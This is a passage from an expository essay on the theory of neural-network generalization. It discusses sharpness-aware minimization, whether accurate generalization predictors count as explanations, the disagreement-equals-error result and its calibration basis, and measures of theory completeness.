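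Some of the original results also fit poorly with the idea that SAM works only by flattening the training loss. The theory behind SAM uses one worst-case change to the weights for the whole training set, but Foret and colleagues got better generalization by computing a separate change for each small group of examples. In an initial experiment, they also got worse results when they computed the gradient of the SAM objective more exactly by including terms they normally drop.

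Researchers have not agreed on an explanation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) still finds a link between flatness and generalization, since SAM reached larger regions of low loss and modestly higher test accuracy. But it concludes that this improvement is fundamentally different from the improvement from training on more data.

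## Whether an accurate predictor explains generalization

Researchers can predict test error without knowing what causes it, just as developers can use SAM without knowing why it works. An accurate predictor might still be part of an explanation, depending on what an explanation has to achieve and whether high accuracy is evidence that the predictor achieves it.

### Three aims for a theory

Nagarajan gives three reasons for wanting a bound on the generalization gap: to explain why networks generalize, to predict how well a given network will do, and to improve training. The same three aims apply to predictors, but what information a predictor may use and how it should be tested depend on the aim.

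| Aim | Information one may use | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | only what the training algorithm had | follows the gap as conditions change |
| Predict | extra data too, preferably without labels | close to the true value, or ranks networks correctly |
| Improve training | whatever the new training method will have | performance of the new method |

The limit on information is strictest for explanations. Held-out images can show that a network generalizes, but they don't explain how training produced a network that does well on images it never used. Nagarajan therefore suggests that an explanation should use no more information than the training algorithm had. A bound can be far higher than the generalization gap and still be explanatory, as long as it rises and falls with the gap. Nagarajan considers getting the effect of training-set size wrong a deeper flaw than missing small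 effects of other settings, though such judgments are partly subjective.

Trained predictors break this rule because their coefficients depend on the test accuracies of many other networks. But following the rule doesn't guarantee an explanation. For example, testing classifiers on a GAN's artificial images follows the rule and predicts generalization gaps well, but doesn't explain them.

The rule may also be too strict. Nagarajan's thesis ends with a dialogue about the rule between an optimist and a pessimist. Suppose photographs fall into a few tight clusters, each containing a single class. This clustering helps explain why a network generalizes, so the optimist sees nothing wrong with citing it, even if the training algorithm had no direct access to it. The pessimist replies that we also need to explain how training found the clusters from a limited number of examples.

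The speakers in the dialogue agree to divide generalization into two parts. The part they call deliberate comes from biases of the training method and from patterns it picked up in the training data. The rest, which they call fortuitous, comes from favourable properties of the data that nobody could have inferred from the training set. An explanation may use outside information about the fortuitous part. The division has some practical value because better training methods can improve only the deliberate part. The speakers leave open how to tell which properties of real images belong to which part.

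### The argument that accuracy is not enough

The case against treating accurate predictors as explanations has four steps:

1. An explanation of generalization must imply what would happen if someone changed the training.
2. A trained predictor captures associations between features and accuracy within one population of networks.
3. These associations may not survive an intervention.
4. So accuracy within that population does not by itself make a predictor an explanation.

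People often demand that explanations answer what-if questions. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that good explanations enable counterfactual reasoning, which is reasoning about what would have happened under other conditions. Mathematical explanations can enable it too, even though nobody can intervene on a theorem. One of Nguyen's examples is the central limit theorem, which explains why normal distributions are so common. It implies, for instance, that averages of many independent quantities would still be roughly normal if the quantities themselves had a different distribution, within certain limits.

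No explanation covers every possible change, though. Dziugaite and colleagues show this with support vector machines, which are simple classifiers with a flat boundary. If one has 100 features and 100,000 training examples, the low capacity of flat boundaries is enough to explain why it generalizes well. If the number of features grows to a million and the classifier generalizes just as well, capacity can no longer explain this, but the size of the margin may. Both explanations are correct within their own range, so it seems fair to expect an explanation to answer what-if questions only over a stated range of changes.

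Predictors capture only associations when their features result from training, as margins and weight statistics do. A predictor trained to minimize squared error can use any feature that accompanies high accuracy, whether it is a cause or a symptom. But Unterthiner and colleagues chose the hyperparameters in the Small CNN Zoo at random, so a regression from hyperparameters to accuracy estimates the effects of changing them, much as a randomized trial would, at least within the range of settings in the zoo. That regression was less accurate than the one on weight statistics, and it doesn't show why a setting has the effect it has.

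### The weight norm of a support vector machine

Dziugaite and colleagues use the same classifiers to show how an association can break. A support vector machine labels an example $x$ by the sign of its score, $w \cdot x$. Training chooses the shortest $w$ for which every training example has a score of at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary. The closest examples have a score of exactly 1, so their distance from the boundary is

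$$\frac{1}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A short $w$ therefore means a large margin, and one valid upper bound on the risk rises with the norm of $w$.

Suppose training gives $w = (3, 4)$. The norm is 5, and the closest training examples are 0.2 from the boundary. Multiplying $w$ by 10 raises the norm to 50 and makes every score ten times as large. No score changes sign, so the classifier labels every example as before and its risk stays the same. If larger norms went with higher risk among ordinary support vector machines, a regression fitted to those machines would wrongly predict a higher risk for the rescaled classifier.

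The norm was associated with the risk only because the training rule fixes the scale of the scores. The data and the training rule together determine the norm, which does not itself control the risk. The intervention leaves the distance to the boundary at 10/50 = 0.2, so the margin passes this test, although one success doesn't prove that the margin is a cause.

This failure arguably matters little, because nobody has much reason to rescale a classifier after training. Dziugaite and colleagues largely accept this point and still see an important role for bounds that rely on such correlations. Experiments can test whether more ordinary changes also break the associations. In theirs, each of 24 fixed measures failed completely under at least one change of setting.

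The argument therefore shows only that an accurate predictor may fail to explain generalization, not that every accurate predictor does. Dziugaite and colleagues also point out that if a set of causes determines some quantity, the true causal formula has the smallest worst-case error over all possible interventions on those causes. This is one reason to treat accuracy across many interventions as evidence of a cause.

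### Why held-out error explains nothing

Even this kind of accuracy isn't enough to explain generalization, as held-out error shows. Held-out error stays accurate however someone changes the training. With a different depth, double the learning rate or rescaled weights, 10,000 fresh labeled images will still give the error to within about 1.4 percentage points. But using it as an explanation amounts to saying that a network does well on new images because it does well on held-out images. Dziugaite and colleagues call it "essentially silent" as a theory.

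A predictor that stays accurate after a change may still not let us predict what the change will do. A held-out estimate, for example, is available only after someone has made the change, trained the network and counted its mistakes. Margins, weight statistics and all other features of finished networks have the same limitation. Even if margins predicted the generalization gap perfectly under every intervention, we would still need to know how dropout affects margins to predict how more dropout would change the gap.

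A full explanation of generalization has to show, first, that training produces networks with a certain property and, second, that networks with this property have a small generalization gap. Nagarajan notes that most research on generalization bounds covers only the second step and leaves the first to specialists in optimization. A predictor that uses features of finished networks can contribute at most to the second step.

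Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that a satisfactory theory must lie between capacity bounds and held-out error. Capacity bounds ignore almost every detail of the data and the training, and they get the effects of width and depth wrong, while held-out error depends on every detail of the learned weights and the data. A theory in between would give up some precision to depend on fewer irrelevant details.

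### Disagreement between two training runs

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and hyperparameters and counted how often the two gave different answers on unlabeled test images. This rate was close to the networks' test error. Nakkiran and Bansal had found the same in 2020 for pairs trained on separate datasets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that, surprisingly, it held approximately even when both networks were trained on the same images and differed only in their starting weights or in the order of the examples. They also gave a theorem about why disagreement predicts test error.

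There is no obvious reason for the two rates to match. If both networks have a test error of 20%, they could make identical mistakes and never disagree, or make mistakes on entirely different images and disagree on 40%. Each row of the table gives averages over 100 ResNet-18s, all trained on 10,000 examples. The CIFAR-100 results are from Nagarajan's thesis.

| Dataset | What differs between runs | Test error (%) | Disagreement (%) | Largest difference the theorem allows (points) |
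|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | training data and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | training data | 34.1 | 35.4 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | starting weights | 33.7 | 30.7 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | order of examples | 33.5 | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | training data and starting weights | 67.9 | 69.5 | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | training data | 68.2 | 69.8 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | starting weights | 68.1 | 59.5 | 38.2 |
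| CIFAR-100 | order of examples | 67.9 | 58.8 | 39.3 |

Unlike a trained predictor, disagreement requires no fitted coefficients or access to the weights. It also tracks small changes in test error across networks of different width, depth and batch size, with R² and Kendall's τ generally above 0.85. Among networks all trained with data augmentation, or all trained without it, R² was around 0.7 and τ around 0.6.

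The theorem concerns the whole set of networks that repeated training runs would produce, called an ensemble. Take a task with two classes, cats and dogs, and let $p$ be the share of runs that label a certain photograph "cat". Two independent runs disagree about it if one answers "cat" and the other "dog", which can happen in two ways:

$$\text{disagreement} = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

Now consider all the photographs with the same $p$. The ensemble is calibrated if a share $p$ of them really are cats. A run mislabels each of these cats with probability $1-p$, and it mislabels each of the dogs, which make up the remaining share $1-p$, with probability $p$. The error is therefore

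$$\text{error} = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

The two rates are equal for every value of $p$, so they are also equal over all photographs. For $p = 0.8$, both are 32%. If only 60% of these photographs were cats, the ensemble would be overconfident. Disagreement would still be 32%, but the error would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 44%.

In a calibrated ensemble, the true labels are distributed like the answers of one more training run. Two runs therefore disagree with each other, on average, as often as one run disagrees with the true labels.

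### What the disagreement theorem explains

Given calibration, the theorem explains why the disagreement rate matches the error rate, but not why either is low. Suppose half of the photographs are cats, and training is useless, so every run guesses and $p$ is 0.5 for every photograph. Disagreement and error are then both 50%. If $p$ is instead 0.99 for every photograph and 99% of them are cats, both are about 2%. The theorem applies in both cases, so it can't show why a training method leads to one and not the other. It also applies to any learning method with some randomness, so it can't identify anything special about neural networks.

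Kirsch and Gal (2022) show in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the expected disagreement is the error that the ensemble's own probabilities predict. Calibration means that these probabilities are right, so the theorem follows almost immediately from the definition. They also call the method circular, because checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, and with labels one can measure the error directly. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and have no theory of when calibration holds.

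Calibration was also least reliable where disagreement was high. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration error rose on both datasets as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. However, the difference between disagreement and test error levelled off, so disagreement predicted test error better than one would expect from calibration alone.

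The theorem concerns averages over many runs, yet Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues got good estimates from a single pair of networks, even though an ensemble of two is badly calibrated. Their measurements show that disagreement varies little from pair to pair, but they don't fully explain why.

The disagreement and error rates can also match without calibration. Nagarajan gives an example in which $p$ is 0.1 for the first half of the photographs and 0.2 for the second, so disagreement averages 25%. If cats make up 25% of the first half and none of the second, the ensemble is poorly calibrated, but its error rates in the two halves are 30% and 20%, which also average 25%.

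Still, the theorem replaces a mysterious match with the more familiar question of why ensembles of networks are often calibrated. The match was worse for the CIFAR-10 pairs that shared their training data, and their calibration error was also about twice as large. This explains why the predictor works, but not why networks generalize.

### Testing a learned rule as a theory

One reply is that the argument against predictors holds them to an unfair standard. Dziugaite and colleagues write that any systematic rule for predicting generalization, "whether learned or invented", can count as a theory to test. This seems right, since how someone arrived at a formula doesn't affect whether it is true.

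Scientists have often found regularities long before they could explain them. Simon and colleagues mention Kepler's laws as a precedent for the scaling laws of neural networks. No theory can yet reliably derive the exponents in the scaling laws from the dataset and architecture.

One regularity that researchers have since partly explained appears in gradient descent on the full training set. With learning rate $\eta$, the largest curvature of the loss typically rises during training and then stays close to $2/\eta$. Part of the reason is that, near the bottom of a valley with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta h$, so the distance grows once $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.1, this threshold is 20. At a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots but ends up closer. At 30, the factor is −2, so each step doubles the distance. Later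 work showed how these growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down. It is less clear why the curvature rises in the first place. Research on heavy-tailed weight spectra has also moved from correlation to theory, so far with less success.

These regularities are short formulas about named quantities, so they give theorists an exact result to derive, whereas boosted trees that combine 56 statistics do not. How widely a rule holds also matters. Nguyen points out that scaling laws hold over many orders of magnitude, but that few other theories of deep learning work far from the conditions in which researchers developed them. Researchers have not tested every trained predictor on unfamiliar datasets or architectures, but those they have tested usually lose accuracy there. One can therefore call trained predictors theories, but most describe only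 a single collection of networks.

Accurate prediction is also only one of seven properties that Simon and colleagues want from a theory. Among other things, they want it to start from a basic description of how networks train and to be intuitive. A regression on trained networks meets neither requirement, although it could uncover a regularity that such a theory later explains.

### Measuring what a theory leaves out

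Predictors can also help by showing how much there is to explain. Suppose a simple theory of generalization has an R² of 0.5. The rest of the variation might be chance, or the theory might be missing something. Economists face the same problem with theories of human behaviour, and Fudenberg and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish the two cases in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). Completeness compares the theory's improvement over a naive guess with the largest improvement that the available features allow:

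$$\kappa = \frac{e_{\text{naive}} - e_{\text{theory}}}{e_{\text{naive}} - e_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $e$ is the prediction error, and a flexible machine-learning model can estimate $e_{\text{best}}$. If $e$ is squared error and the naive guess is the mean, $\kappa$ is the theory's R² divided by the best R².

On the Small CNN Zoo's CIFAR-10 networks, a logit-linear formula using the 56 weight statistics has an R² of 0.727, and boosted trees using the same statistics reach 0.984. The formula's completeness is 0.727/0.984, or 74%, so about a quarter of the predictable variation must come from more complicated relations between the statistics and accuracy. On MNIST, completeness is 0.920/0.993, or 93%. If an even better predictor exists, both percentages are too high.

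A theory's measured completeness depends on the features and the data, as *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* warns. It also doesn't identify causes. Training and test accuracy are almost equal throughout the Small CNN Zoo, so if training accuracy were among the features, the theory that the two are always equal would be nearly complete, but it would explain nothing about networks that overfit.

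A theory can also reach high completeness because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which checks for this by measuring how badly a theory fits invented data. The margin regression is fairly restrictive by this standard. If the 216 DEMOGEN CNNs had random gaps, a linear formula with 20 features would explain only about 20/215, or 9%, of the variation on average, while large enough boosted trees could fit nearly all of it. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) finds that machine-learning algorithms generally score high on completeness, and its comparison of economic models suggests an inherent trade-off between completeness and restrictiveness.

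Completeness normally scores a theory using its best-fitting coefficients, even if the theory didn't predict them. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter version that scores the whole range of predictions a theory allows, so a theory scores lower if many of those predictions fit badly. The stricter version suits the margin regression, whose coefficients were positive for some layers and statistics and negative for others. The claim that "margins matter" allows any combination of signs, so it deserves less credit than a theory that specified the signs in advance.

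### Predictors as a source of hypotheses

A predictor that explains nothing can still point researchers to something worth explaining. For example, Unterthiner and colleagues observed that good and bad networks differ in the range of their biases, but they could not say what causes the difference.

Research on disagreement came closer to explaining generalization. Nakkiran and Bansal considered a simple explanation in which every photograph is either easy, so that every run labels it correctly, or hard, so that every run picks a label at random. With ten classes, two runs would disagree about a hard photograph 90% of the time, and each would be wrong 90% of the time. Both rates would be zero on easy photographs, so disagreement would equal error on each individual photograph.

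In real networks, disagreement is higher than error for many photographs and lower for many others, and the differences roughly cancel out. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that applies to groups of photographs instead of single ones, and arrived at calibration. The predictor was precise enough for them to ask a clear question, and it helped them rule out one answer.

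This supports using predictors to find hypotheses, but it doesn't show that those hypotheses are true. Nguyen notes that several plausible explanations often fit the same network behaviour, and that researchers propose many of them only after seeing it. Choosing between them takes a new experiment, preferably one where they predict different results.

### Separate goals or a trade-off

Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers often confuse explanation with prediction. Shmueli mainly criticizes the assumption, common in fields that use statistics to test causal theories, that models with high explanatory power must also predict well. With trained predictors, it is tempting to assume the reverse and treat a high R² as a sign of understanding. The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), summarizing Shmueli, adds that many scientific fields rarely use predictive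 modelling to develop theory.

Prediction and explanation are each possible without the other. Scaling laws predict loss well, although nobody has fully explained them. Nguyen observes that classical generalization bounds help explain why more training data improves generalization, even though they are too loose to predict a network's error.

A stronger claim would be that a predictor must lose accuracy to explain more. The CIFAR-10 networks in the Small CNN Zoo seem to fit this pattern. The last R² in the table is a rough estimate based on an assumed mean accuracy of about 30% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

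| What the predictor uses | When it is available | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hyperparameters | before training | 0.934 |
| 56 weight statistics | after training | 0.984 |
| Mistakes on 10,000 fresh test images | after training and testing | about 0.997 |

Predictors are more accurate when their inputs are closer to the result they predict. But a predictor that needs a finished network can't by itself predict how a change in training would affect generalization, and one that needs test results takes as input what it was meant to explain.

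Explanation and predictive accuracy trade off in practice, but not in principle. The hyperparameters, training data and random seed together determine the trained weights, so someone who fully understood training could predict as accurately from those as from the weights. The regression on hyperparameters has a lower R² because knowledge about training is missing. Explanation and prediction are separate goals, and they compete mainly because it is much easier to raise R² by measuring something closer to the result than by working out how training leads to it.
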